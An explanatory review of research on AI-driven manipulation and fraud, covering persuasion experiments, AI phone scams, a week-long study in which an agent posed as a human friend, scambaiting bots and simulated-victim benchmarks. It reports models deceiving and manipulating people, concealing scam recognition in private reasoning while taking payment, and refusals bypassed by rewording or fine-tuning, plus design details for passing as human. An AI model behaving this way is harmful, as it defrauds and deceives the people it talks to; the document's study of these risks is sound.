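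Participants in India also responded differently from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, they were more likely to make commitments, including financial ones, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. But these comparisons pool all three groups, including the people who read the cards, so the differences could reflect a greater general willingness to sign, donate or try a supplement rather than more effective manipulation by the model. Still, results from British and American volunteers may not apply to people elsewhere.

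### Do manipulative tactics work?

In the policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues used another language model to check every response for eight manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to fear or guilt. The model told to manipulate used at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of its responses. The model given only a covert goal, with no instruction to use the tactics, did so in 8.8%.

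The share of people who donated was almost the same with both models, 14.7% with the first and 14.6% with the second, even though one gave more than three times as many manipulative responses as the other. The small differences in belief could be due to chance. People were less likely to change their beliefs when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it attacked an opposing group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around them. No tactic was significantly associated with behaviour. These are correlations, and a model may well turn to guilt when a conversation is already going badly.

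On finance and health, models told to manipulate were sometimes more persuasive. In the health experiments, the share of flipped beliefs rose from 41% to 55% with that instruction. The cause of the increase is unclear because the researchers didn't count tactics in those conversations, and the two models' instructions also differed on deception.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, likewise found that giving an assistant a hidden aim mattered more than giving it a list of tactics. They gave 233 people hypothetical problems about either purchases or emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with someone. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants discussed the problems with an assistant that tried to help them, one with a hidden aim, or one with a hidden aim and a list of established psychological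 strategies.

With purchases, participants switched to a harmful option in about 61% of cases with the second assistant and 60% with the third, which had the list of strategies. With the helpful assistant, they did so in 28% of cases according to the main results, though the paper's abstract gives 36%. With emotional problems, the figures were 42% for both manipulative assistants and 13% for the helpful one. Most participants still described the manipulative assistants as helpful. In the purchase scenarios, 13% of those who talked to the second assistant mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 29% for the third. The extra tactics seem to have made the manipulation easier to notice without making it more effective.

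These gaps of about 30 points are similar to those for changed beliefs in Google DeepMind's finance experiments, and larger than those on policy and health. But the comparison was different because the helpful assistant here actively pointed people towards the good option, so the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Each group also had only about 39 people, and they had nothing at stake when changing a hypothetical purchase.

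In the Puppet study, by Shen and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon, 1,035 participants asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the group, the model had a harmful hidden aim (for example, encouraging unnecessary spending), a benign one, or none. In some versions, it also received a profile of the participant. Beliefs moved by 3.3 points on average, but the typical person barely moved, and individual changes varied widely. The average covers every group, including those without a harmful aim, so it is a poor measure of how well manipulation worked.

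The study's main contribution is a test of automatic manipulation detectors. Shen and colleagues compared the scores four existing methods gave the conversations with how far each person's belief had moved. Only a general rating of persuasiveness correlated significantly with the change, and the correlation was weak (0.14, where 1 would be a perfect match). Models asked directly to predict the new belief did better, with correlations of about 0.4 between predicted and actual changes. Detectors that look for manipulative language may still help find attempts, but neither this study nor the one at Google DeepMind supports using them to estimate how much damage an attempt does.

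### Mock phone scams

In the experiments above, people knew or could suspect that they were talking to an AI. A scam caller instead pretends to be human and asks for something specific. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that did this over the phone ("vishing" is short for voice phishing). The system transcribed what the person said, used GPT-4-Turbo to write a reply, and read it aloud in a synthetic voice, with no human operator during the call.

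The 240 participants played employees of an invented company who held both sensitive and harmless information. The researchers split them into four groups. One received no warning about phone scams, and the other three received increasingly explicit warnings. Overall, 52% of participants disclosed sensitive information, compared with 77% of those who received no warning and 33% of those who received the strongest one. About two-thirds of participants found the conversation realistic. Each successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

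The effect of the warnings is more informative than the overall rate of disclosure. The secrets were invented, and some participants may have given them up because they thought the researchers wanted them to. The experiment also had no human callers, so it can't show whether the AI was better or worse than an ordinary scammer. Even so, a third of people gave up the information after a strong warning, which suggests that awareness alone would not stop such calls from working.

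*Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams* (2024) is easy to confuse with this experiment because of its title, but it tested whether agents could carry out the practical steps of a scam once the victim was cooperating, not whether they could win that cooperation. Both papers used 2024 technology, and synthetic voices and response times have changed since, so they are best read as early evidence that the approach works at all.

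### Do small choices predict costly ones?

Participants in these experiments risked a few dollars at most, so researchers have to infer what would happen at higher stakes from petitions, small bonuses and changes of opinion.

How much a model changes someone's opinion is a poor guide to whether they will take even a small action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models try to persuade 14,779 people in the UK to support real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions. It was the least effective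 of eight at getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

Opinions also changed mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition, while signatures came mostly from people who already did. So it is risky to infer from a model's lead over human debaters that it would be better at getting someone to act against their interests.

The petition experiments give some idea of how the models' influence changes as actions become more demanding. In the first experiment, the models raised signing by 12.8 percentage points and donations by 4.9% of the participant's bonus. They also got people to do 2.3 more clicks, out of 100, on a dull task that earned money for the cause, but this effect was no longer significant when one of the eight petitions was excluded. The measures use different units, so they can't establish a precise trend, but they fit the common-sense view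 that people resist more when an action takes money or effort.

However, there is some evidence that donations don't drop sharply when people have more money to give, though the researchers only tested bonuses from £0.50 to £4. For the two larger bonuses, the models raised donations by about 12p, or roughly 4% of the average amount available, which is close to the overall figure.

The strongest evidence on real money comes from Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 comparison of Claude Opus 4.6 with professional fundraisers. Participants received a £1 bonus, and either Claude or a fundraiser asked them to donate to Save the Children, a charity the fundraisers' firm had worked for. Compared with an unrelated chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21p and the fundraisers raised it by 7p. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

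Giving 21p to a well-known charity hardly goes against the donor's interests, though, and Google DeepMind's tasks have the same problem. In the finance experiments, participants believed that their invested bonus could double, stay the same or halve. If those outcomes were equally likely, investing was a sensible choice, because it would return about 17% more on average than keeping the money. Asking to see a financial adviser also counted as a success for the model, but it would protect many people from a real investment scam. These tasks measure whether a model can prompt an action, not whether it can overcome someone's reasons for refusing a harmful one.

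Other features of the experiments could bias the results in either direction. Participants are paid for their attention, and they may trust an assistant more because it is part of a study. A stranger who sends an unsolicited message has neither advantage. But researchers also tend to exclude vulnerable people, as Sabour and colleagues did, while scammers look for them. A scammer can also promise large returns and spend weeks on one person.

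The average effect may be the wrong quantity to measure. In Herley's model, a scammer can profit when very few targets pay, if each one pays enough. An experiment could therefore find almost no average effect on large payments while missing the few people who would hand over everything. Small-stakes tests can't identify those people either, because someone who donates 50p after a pleasant chat may be quite different from someone who would send their savings to a person they have never met.

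## Can a model keep a person's trust for days and then use it?

Romance-baiting scams involve weeks of friendly messages, which a ten-minute experiment can't reproduce. Gressel and colleagues came closest in early 2025, when they had volunteers text for a week with an AI agent that the volunteers believed was a person. At the end of the week, the agent asked for a favour. The experiment shows that an agent could pass as human for a week with people who had agreed to keep chatting. *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI in fraud, also treats the result as "direct empirical evidence" that AI already outperforms human operators at building trust and getting people to comply, but the evidence for that is much weaker.

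### Seven days with two partners

The team recruited 36 volunteers from the first author's university community and related networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten others dropped out, leaving 22 people from 12 countries. They had signed up for a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each texted two partners over WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each partner. One partner was a person from the university and the other was the agent, but the participants thought both were people.

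The agent and the human partners both followed a seven-day plan based on scam manuals and victims' chats. The human partners had received six hours of training. Conversations stayed platonic, starting with small talk and becoming more personal by midweek. On the fifth day, the agent mentioned that it was helping a friend improve a productivity app, and on the seventh it asked the participant to install the app and review it. The human partners recommended a puzzle game instead. Both apps were harmless, and installing one stood in for joining a fake investment platform.

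### How the agent passed as a person

Each of the agent's components made up for a weakness of a bare chatbot. For memory, the agent started each day with a new text containing the persona's life story, the goal, the plan for the day, a summary of every earlier day, and the last 20 messages. It added new messages as they arrived. This let the agent refer back to the first day without rereading the whole week, and the daily restart gave it some sense of time passing. But it sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself a second time.

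Another component made the replies look less like a chatbot's. It split long replies into several short messages, loosened the punctuation and added a few typos. It also delayed each reply, usually by minutes, so that the agent seemed to be online but not waiting for messages.

If the participant hadn't written for a long time, the re-engagement component used a second model to read the conversation and judge whether the person seemed open to more contact or had already said goodnight. If more contact seemed welcome, the agent sent a short message to restart the chat. It didn't start conversations overnight.

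No person wrote or approved the agent's messages, so the experiment meets the autonomy test set out earlier. But the researchers had decided in advance which topics to raise each day, when to bring up the app and when to make the request. A criminal could do the same, since one plan can serve thousands of conversations. The experiment didn't examine whether a model could devise such a plan for a particular target and change it when the target reacts badly.

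### Did people trust the agent more?

After the seven days, before learning that one partner was an AI, participants rated both partners on statements scored from 1 to 5. The statements came from established questionnaires, which the team shortened and adapted to online chat. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if people in general trusted both partners equally.

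| Scale | What it measures | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether the participant could confide in the partner | 0.004 |
| Connection | Whether the chats left the participant feeling closer, happier or less lonely | 0.020 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.076 |
| Virtual trust | Whether the participant trusted the partner online and felt comfortable sharing personal details | 0.085 |
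| Overall | Average of the four scales | 0.007 |

*AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) reports that the agent scored higher than the human partners on every scale, with an average trust score of 3.78 compared with 3.31. If those are the overall scores, the p-value of 0.007 implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of about 0.14 to 0.80 points, so the true advantage could be slight or quite large. The team ran five tests, which raises the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. A common correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, giving 0.01. At that threshold, the differences in emotional trust and the overall score remain significant, but the difference in connection no longer does.

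Participants described the agent as a good listener who was always positive and interested in them. They also sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages. Part of the agent's advantage may have been that it was more available, much as the models' lead in the previous section's debating experiments depended on how much they could write. Availability would help a real scammer too, particularly in competition with workers who each handle dozens of chats at once. But the scores don't separate the effect of availability from any special skill at emotional manipulation.

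The design may also have exaggerated the difference, because every participant dealt with both partners in the same week. A polite but busy person can seem cold next to someone who asks about your day every few hours. Most scam targets don't have a second partner to compare.

### Did they do what it asked?

The agent got 46% of the 22 participants (ten people) to install its app, and the human partners got 18% (four people). Gressel and colleagues call the agent's rate "significantly higher", but they report p-values only for the trust scales.

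Because every participant received both requests, the proper test looks at how each person responded to the two. People who installed both apps, or neither, don't help to show which partner was more persuasive. Suppose two people installed both. Then eight installed only the agent's app and two installed only the human's. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of those ten people would be as likely to end up in one group as in the other, like a coin landing heads or tails. The chance of a split at least as uneven as eight to two, in either direction, is:

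2 × (1 + 10 + 45) / 2¹⁰ = 112/1,024 ≈ 0.11

Whether the difference is statistically significant depends on how many people installed both apps, which the percentages don't show. If nobody did, the p-value is 0.18, and if three people did, it is 0.07. If all four people who installed a human partner's app also installed the agent's, it is 0.03. The difference is significant at the usual 0.05 level only in the last case. That case is plausible, since some people will install almost anything a friend suggests, but the published figures don't establish it.

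The requests weren't equivalent either. The agent asked for help with something it had supposedly worked on, which makes refusing feel a little unkind, whereas the human partner recommended a game. The researchers told Greenberg that two identical requests would have made participants suspicious. That is a good reason to use two apps, but the team could have swapped the requests between the agent and the human partner for half the participants, which would have cancelled out the effect of the request.

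Greenberg describes the human partner as an expert in romance scams, but the paper describes university staff with two days of training who lacked a real scammer's months of experience and the desperation of people working under coercion. It concludes that their results probably understate what a criminal group can achieve. The agent may therefore have beaten trained beginners, and how it would do against an experienced scam worker is unknown.

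Other parts of the design affect how well the study's compliance rates predict what would happen in practice. The partners introduced themselves as part of the study team, so participants had good reason to think that an app they recommended was safe. Participants had also agreed to chat every day, whereas a scammer would have to hold a stranger's attention. Ten of the 32 people who started the main study left anyway. The researchers attribute this to lack of time or interest rather than harm, but many real campaigns would fail because the target lost interest. Counting everyone who left as a refusal lowers the compliance rates to 31% for the agent and 13% for the human partners. Anyone who withdrew left both partners, so the withdrawals probably didn't distort the comparison between them much.

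Gressel and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and argue that some of them make the danger look smaller than it is. University volunteers are probably more used to digital deception than many scam victims. In a real operation, the agent could also build trust and then hand the target to a human specialist before any money came up, as scam workers already do. This second argument is persuasive, and it makes the trust scores, which are also better supported, more important than the app result. But someone still has to turn that trust into a large payment, and the researchers say their 46% doesn't predict financial losses.

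A replication would need only about 50 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, if the true rates are close to the observed ones. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication or a longer trial. The experiment used models that are now old, so repeating it with current ones would also show how much has changed. The team has since rechecked whether newer models would pretend to be human. Greenberg reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted to being an AI, while ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it under some kinds of questioning.

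### How the agent dealt with suspicion

Only one participant worked out unprompted that a partner was an AI, according to Greenberg. Others had doubts, usually because the agent seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked an agent posing as a software engineer whether it was using AI to write its replies. It said it was typing between work projects, and the participant believed it. When the agent forgot a name, its apology for being forgetful was enough to satisfy the participant.

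However, once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since people reinterpret small oddities once they know the truth, as scam victims often do. That is probably part of the explanation, but the researchers hadn't said which partner was the AI, so the conversations must have contained real clues. Participants hadn't acted on those clues earlier because they had no reason to look for them.

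A warning might not let 20 people in 22 catch such an agent, because choosing between two partners is much easier than judging one, particularly when you know that exactly one is artificial. But people may be quicker to suspect AI in late 2026 than they were in early 2025. A later experiment could test the effect of a warning by telling half the participants at the start that some online friends are bots.

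### AI agents that deceive scammers

Scambaiters pose as victims to waste fraudsters' time or to collect information, such as the bank accounts that victims pay into. Several teams now use language models for this. The model plays the victim, but it still has to keep up a false identity for days and deceive an experienced liar who expects tricks.

*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system that ran 37 invented people on the social networks Bluesky and Truth Social for seven weeks in the summer of 2025. It waited for scammers to make contact, and 4,725 accounts did. The team chose to talk to 568. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) analyses a system that wrote to known scam email addresses over five months, using replies drafted by a ChatGPT model.

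| | Chatterbox | Email system |
|---|---|---|
| Scammers who conversed | 568 | 1,285 of 2,638 contacted |
| Average conversation | 44 messages over 7.8 days | 13 messages over 10.6 days |
| Longest conversation | 46 days | 139 days |
| Information obtained | Cryptocurrency address in 2.9% of conversations, Cash App account in 3.7% | Details of accounts used to receive victims' money in 17.7% of all attempts |
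| Human involvement | People approved the first ten exchanges and checked later ones at intervals | A person reviewed every message |

These averages make both systems look a little better than they were. Chatterbox's figures exclude conversations of fewer than ten turns, and the email averages exclude scammers who never replied, about half of whom had abandoned their addresses. A long conversation can also involve infrequent contact. The 139-day email exchange contained 20 messages, or about one a week. Siadati and colleagues report a disclosure rate of 32% among scammers who replied to the emails, although 466 disclosures from 1,285 conversations would be 36%.

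Even so, hundreds of these conversations lasted at least as long as the experiment by Gressel and colleagues, with people who had not promised a researcher they would keep talking. Chatterbox also kept its story consistent when scammers moved the chat from social media to WhatsApp, which happened in about a third of conversations. Those conversations had a median of 55 to 73 messages, compared with about 20 for the rest, though scammers probably suggested the move mainly to people they already considered promising.

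The deployments also show that designers can work around a model's poor sense of time. In early trials, Chatterbox would say good morning in the evening or ignore a gap of several days. The team added the persona's local time to each message and wrote rules about working hours and when to apologise for a late reply. After that, the timing became more believable.

At its busiest, Chatterbox used about $2 of computing a day for all its conversations. At that rate, the full seven weeks would cost about 20 cents per scammer, not counting phones, staff and other infrastructure. In Herley's terms, the model adds almost nothing to the cost of pursuing one more person.

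### How much did people help?

People supervised both systems. For the first 120 days of the email deployment, operators read each message before it went out but didn't edit it. For another 34 days, they could edit the drafts, and they sent 69% of them unchanged. The system obtained account details in 17.8% of attempts when operators didn't edit and 17.3% when they could, which suggests that the edits made little difference to its success rate. This is only a rough comparison because the team didn't assign scammers to the two arrangements at random.

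Siadati and colleagues also found that scammers disclosed their accounts sooner when people could edit, after an average of 3.8 days instead of 8.9, which they attribute to human guidance. But the phase with human editing lasted only 34 days, so disclosures that would have taken longer weren't counted, which may explain some of the gap.

Other teams still rely on people to step in when a conversation goes wrong. The system in *Anansi* (2026), which talks to job scammers over text message, WhatsApp and Telegram, calls in a human when one of its replies might look artificial. *The Imitation Game* (2025) used language models to engage 53 sellers of illicit services across 98 Telegram groups.

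Commercial systems operate on a larger scale but mostly provide evidence about shorter deceptions. CommBank (2025), an Australian bank, says that its partner Apate.ai deploys thousands of text and voice bots against scammers every day. GSMA (2025), the mobile industry's trade association, reports in a case study that Apate.ai's phone bots kept scammers talking for up to 54 minutes. A single call doesn't require a bot to remember anything from one day to the next.

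### Did the scammers notice?

In most of Chatterbox's conversations, scammers tested whether the persona was real. Some asked directly, and others asked for a selfie, as happened in 20% of conversations. On WhatsApp, the only platform where the system could send pictures, it answered 84% of selfie requests with a synthetic photograph. In early trials with OpenAI models and Meta's Llama 3, the replies were long and unnatural, and some scammers asked whether they were talking to an AI. Two newer Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, produced more natural conversations.

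It is hard to turn any of this into a detection rate. A scammer who stops replying may have spotted the bot, found a better target or lost the account. Continued replies don't prove that the scammer believes the bot is a person either, since a worker with a quota might keep going despite some doubt.

Playing a victim also leaves room for mistakes, because seeming slow, confused or bad with technology makes the persona more convincing. Some Nigerian scammers used the word "alaye" to check whether they were talking to a fellow fraudster. Chatterbox replied that it didn't know the word, as a real victim would have. The scammers also sent about twice as many messages as Chatterbox did, and if they went quiet, it let the conversation end.

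Getting a scammer to share bank details doesn't take much persuasion, because the scammer wants the victim to know where to send the money. Sharing them is against the scammer's interests, since investigators can report the account to a bank, but it feels like progress at the time. People have a much more obvious reason to refuse when a manipulator asks for their savings.

Satyam, Siadati and colleagues (2026), in *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting*, model the scammer's problem mathematically. In their model, each reply makes the scammer more or less confident that the other side is a real victim. Giving up on a real victim means losing a payment, while trusting a bot can expose a bank account. A simplified version shows why scammers might tolerate a lot of odd behaviour. Let V be the average gain from continuing with a real victim, L the loss from continuing with a bot, and b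 the scammer's estimate of the probability that it is a bot. Continuing is worthwhile if:

(1 − b)V > bL, which means b < V / (V + L)

If V is $400 and L is $100, the scammer should continue until they are 80% sure that they are talking to a bot. Suppose they start at 10%, and each strange reply is three times as likely to come from a bot as from a person. Each one then triples the odds, which start at 1 to 9. After one strange reply the probability is 25%, after two it is 50%, and after three it is 75%. The scammer should give up only after the fourth. (The numbers are invented, and the calculation treats each strange reply as independent evidence.)

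Someone deciding whether to send their savings to an online friend faces very different stakes. If being wrong would hurt them 20 times as much as the relationship benefits them, then by the same formula they should stop once they see about a 5% chance that something is wrong. Real victims don't make this calculation, and a manipulator tries hard to keep them from making it. But a system that can keep a scammer hopeful for a month could lose a cautious target as soon as it mentions money.

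Scammers may also become harder to fool, since Satyam and colleagues expect them to screen more carefully as baiting agents spread and as they automate their own side of the conversation. In the model, defenders end up with the advantage if both sides improve at the same pace, but that result depends on assumptions about costs and detection that nobody has yet checked in the field. The conversation lengths from 2025 were recorded when most scammers had probably met few baiting agents.

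### Attachment beyond the first week

Gressel and colleagues stopped after seven days partly to limit participants' attachment, but some became attached anyway. One called the agent's company "almost addictive", and another wrote after the reveal that they couldn't believe their new friend wasn't real. The survey measured trust in each partner once, at the end, so it is unclear whether that trust was still growing or had levelled off. Over the months of a real scam, the target could also become more dependent on the relationship.

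*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) compared first conversations with people and with AI. The AI created more closeness than people did in emotionally engaging conversations, but only when participants thought it was human. This fits the higher trust scores in the week-long experiment, and it suggests that an agent would lose some of its advantage if the target learned it was an AI.

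The bond might survive a target's discovery that they are talking to a machine. Gressel and colleagues cite other studies in which people formed strong one-sided attachments to chatbots such as Replika, a companion app whose users know from the start that it is artificial. But a scam target who finds out in the third week also learns that their friend has been lying to them, and might start to question the investment advice.

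## What do tests with simulated victims show?

Many researchers have a second language model simulate the victim, which lets them test requests that nobody could ethically put to real people. They can also run a thousand conversations for a few dollars. The results are good evidence of what models will do, but poor evidence of how many people would be successfully manipulated.

### How a test works

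Most of these tests use three models. One plays the manipulator and receives a goal. Another plays the target and receives a description of a person. A third, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it, for example on whether the target agreed to pay or how manipulative the messages were. In some studies, people score the transcripts instead or check a sample of the judge's scores.

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model can get a retired teacher to lend $300 to an online friend. They tell a target model to play the teacher, Ruth, who is lonely and careful with money but would help a friend in an emergency. The model being tested, posing as the friend, first chats with Ruth about her garden, then mentions that its car has broken down. On the fourth turn Ruth replies that she will send the money tomorrow, and the judge records a success.

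The simulated Ruth has no real money to lose when she promises the loan. A real person would also have until the next day to change her mind or mention the loan to her daughter. The researchers decided in advance what would persuade Ruth, including an emergency, so the test partly measures whether the manipulator happens to mention one.

The judge can distort the result too, especially when successes are rare. Suppose it spots 90% of real successes but counts 5% of failures as successes. If the manipulator succeeds in 20 of 1,000 conversations, the judge will count about 18 of those and 49 of the 980 failures as successes. The measured success rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%.

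### How often does the victim pay?

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, had eight models try to scam one another in 18,648 English and Chinese conversations. They paired every model with every other model and with itself, used ten types of fraud, and stopped each conversation after ten turns. Two annotators checked every outcome. In Chinese, the scam succeeded in 4.1% of conversations and the victim identified it in 38%. In English, it succeeded in 5.4% and the victim identified it in 33%. The rest ran out of turns or broke down, mostly because a model's safety training interfered.

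The success rate depended heavily on which model played the victim, and at least as much on which played the scammer. In English, scammers succeeded in 16.5% of conversations with Qwen-Max, the easiest victim, and in 0.8% with DeepSeek-R1. As the scammer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 14.5% of its English conversations, while Qwen-Max had the lowest rate, at 0.4%.

*I Do Intend to Deliver*, by Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure, reports a far higher success rate. In this test, a seller on a marketplace site offers free patio furniture and asks the buyer for a delivery fee in advance. The same model played both seller and buyer. The buyer paid in 61% of all conversations, and in 73% of those in which the model went along with its role.

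The buyers' instructions explain much of the gap. Yuan and colleagues told their victims little beyond the situation, though a sample prompt hints at caution by describing the other person as someone who "claims to be" from customer service. Squire's four buyers all wanted the furniture and were willing to pay for delivery, and their instructions stated what would reassure them. The "cautious" buyer would accept paying half now and half on delivery, and the seller's instructions were to offer those terms. This buyer paid in 92% of the conversations in which the seller followed its instructions.

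Only the "guarded" buyer, who wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found, was hard to convince, and paid in 21% of conversations. Some sellers responded by inventing an identity. Kimi K3 gave this buyer a made-up phone number in 16 conversations and received payment in all 16. But both sides had been told that nothing existed outside the chat, so the buyer could not call the number and find that nobody answered, as a real buyer could.

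The 5% and the 61% therefore measure how two sets of simulated victims followed their instructions, and neither can serve as an estimate for people. Squire's test does show that current models can handle the conversation competently. The models kept to the story, answered objections and, in some cases, made up an identity that nobody had suggested.

### Will models run a scam when asked?

Squire mainly wanted to know whether models would agree to play the seller. She gave ten models a plain description of the role and did not try to get around their safeguards. Each model had 120 conversations. The table leaves out conversations where the buyer walked away or nothing was settled.

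| Model | Refused, or warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Got paid in advance | Got paid after recognising a possible scam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1 | 2 | 104 | 9 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 10 | 102 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 4 | 99 | 29 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0 | 1 | 92 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 29 | 90 | Reasoning not readable |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 12 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 41 | 78 | 65 |
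| Muse Spark | 55 | 1 | 58 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 88 | 25 | 25 |
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The results in the payment column don't clearly show that models were willing to defraud, because the seller's instructions never said that the furniture didn't exist or wouldn't arrive. The instructions were to discourage the buyer from collecting the furniture and to get the fee in advance. That is suspicious, but a model could have believed the job was honest and still taken the money.

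The last column is better evidence. Squire searched the models' messages and private reasoning for signs that they had recognised a possible scam, and a human coder agreed with these labels in 97 of 100 sampled conversations. Sellers showed such signs in 472 conversations. In 339 of these the buyer kept the money, and in the other 133 the seller took it anyway. In one conversation, for example, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because it did "intend to deliver", although it had no furniture and no way to deliver any. In all but three of the 133 cases, the signs appeared only in the private reasoning, so someone reading the chat would have seen an ordinary sale.

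Refusal rates alone would also understate how often Opus protected the buyer. It refused or warned the buyer in only seven conversations, but in 88 others it let the buyer pay on delivery, which defeats the scam. Squire argues that tests should score what happens to the victim's money, and her results support that. A company checking its own model would want to measure refusals and warnings too, because a model that just lets the buyer pay on delivery protects that buyer but doesn't alert anyone to the scammer.

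### Arguing for harm

FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, tests models' willingness to persuade with its Attempt to Persuade Eval, described in *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025). A model is instructed to convince a simulated user of a statement that the user initially disagrees with. A judge decides whether each message is an attempt to persuade, regardless of its effect. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to conspiracy theories and calls for violence, human trafficking or other serious crimes.

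Every model argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o also tried to persuade the user of 59 of the 100 most harmful ones, but it refused all 100 times when the researchers asked for direct help with the same acts. Its safety training had evidently covered assisting with a crime much better than talking someone else into one. That gap is relevant to manipulation campaigns, in which the model is used to get another person to act.

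Newer models generally attempted persuasion less often, though not consistently. FAR.AI reported in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* that attempts had fallen greatly in later models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic after it shared its results with the companies. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, then found rates near zero for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the most harmful statements, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, compared with 35% for the previous Gemini Pro model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so these figures mainly show that a company's next model can be much worse than its last.

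Gemini 3 Pro's behavior also depended on its reasoning setting and the wording of its instructions. It tried to persuade in about 90% of the most harmful cases when set to reason briefly, and in about 25% when set to reason at length. Removing two sentences from the instructions, one of which presented the task as research, lowered its rate to 75%. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at either reasoning level.

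The scam tests also suggest that a model's willingness to play a scammer depends on how the request is worded. Yuan and colleagues openly told their models to play a scammer, and had to leave out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused at the first turn. Squire's prompt never used the word "scam", and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro played the seller in all 120 conversations. The two studies also used different models and scams, so the wording may not be the only cause. Results can also depend on the language used. When GLM-4.6 played the scammer in the study by Yuan and colleagues, 53% of conversations broke down in Chinese, compared with 4% in English.

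A criminal can try several wordings, languages and models and keep whichever works, so the most compliant result a researcher can find is more informative about misuse than the average. Criminals may also be able to train a model to stop refusing. After Kowal and colleagues retrained GPT-4o through OpenAI's own customisation service, it almost never refused even the most harmful requests.

A model that tries to persuade at the start of a conversation may not keep trying. When Kowal and colleagues extended the test to ten turns, the models attempted persuasion less often as the conversations went on, because they drifted to other subjects or the models began agreeing with the user. But both models tested, GPT-4o and a small Llama model, are old, and a purpose-built agent could restate the goal each day, as the one in the week-long experiment did.

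### Scoring manipulative tactics

A model can agree to a task and still pursue it honestly, so *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined how models try to influence people. It used 1,000 written scenarios in which someone asks an AI assistant for help with something such as a purchase, a life decision or an emotional problem. The assistant had a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses. After four turns, a judge rated the assistant's use of each of 15 tactics, such as false urgency and encouraging dependence, from 0 to 10.

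Of the 13 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 scored highest, averaging above 30 out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored lower than all four, although people rate it about as highly for general use. If the scores are right, capable models are not necessarily manipulative.

However, there are good reasons to doubt the scores. The judge was told that even one extra sympathetic sentence could count as manipulation and that it should not give zeros lightly. It also read the assistant's private planning, which the assistant had been prompted to write with its hidden objective in mind. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for how strict each annotator was, the judge's total scores had a correlation of 0.459 with human ratings of 1,680 conversations. This means that the judge's scores account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human ratings (0.459² ≈ 0.21), though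 the researchers call the correlation strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

GPT-4o, which served as the judge, may be bad at fine distinctions. When Kowal and colleagues had models write messages at set levels of persuasiveness, GPT-4o correctly distinguished attempts to persuade from non-attempts 86% of the time, but it named the right level on a 100-point scale only 2% of the time. Their own test therefore measures only whether an attempt took place.

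Yue and colleagues also report that manipulation worked, because simulated users showed less resistance to more manipulative assistants (a correlation of −0.89). But the same judge scored manipulation and resistance in one reading, so a judge who thought a conversation looked manipulative would probably also think the user had given in. The simulated users, again played by GPT-4o, were told to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the assistant targeted their weaknesses. The correlation therefore can't show which tactics would work on a person.

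The most useful part of the study may be its comparison of instructions. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek V3.2 to give objective information and respect the user's autonomy, its scores for encouraging dependence and for emotional blackmail fell by 1.41 and 1.03 points. When they told it to push for a particular outcome, those scores rose by 0.70 and 0.36. The same changes in instructions had almost no effect on how well users resisted GPT-5.4. Oddly, asking DeepSeek for objectivity raised its score for hiding its aims behind a neutral manner, though the judge may have scored real neutrality as a tactic.

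### Lies that build up

All the tests above last a dozen turns at most, so they can't show what happens when a model has to deal with the consequences of its earlier lies. *LH-Deception* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models 14 linked tasks at an imaginary start-up, where each report built on previous ones. A second model played a supervisor who gave feedback and whose trust in the first model could rise or fall. Random events added pressure, such as investors threatening to withdraw. At the end, a third model read the whole history and marked each deceptive step.

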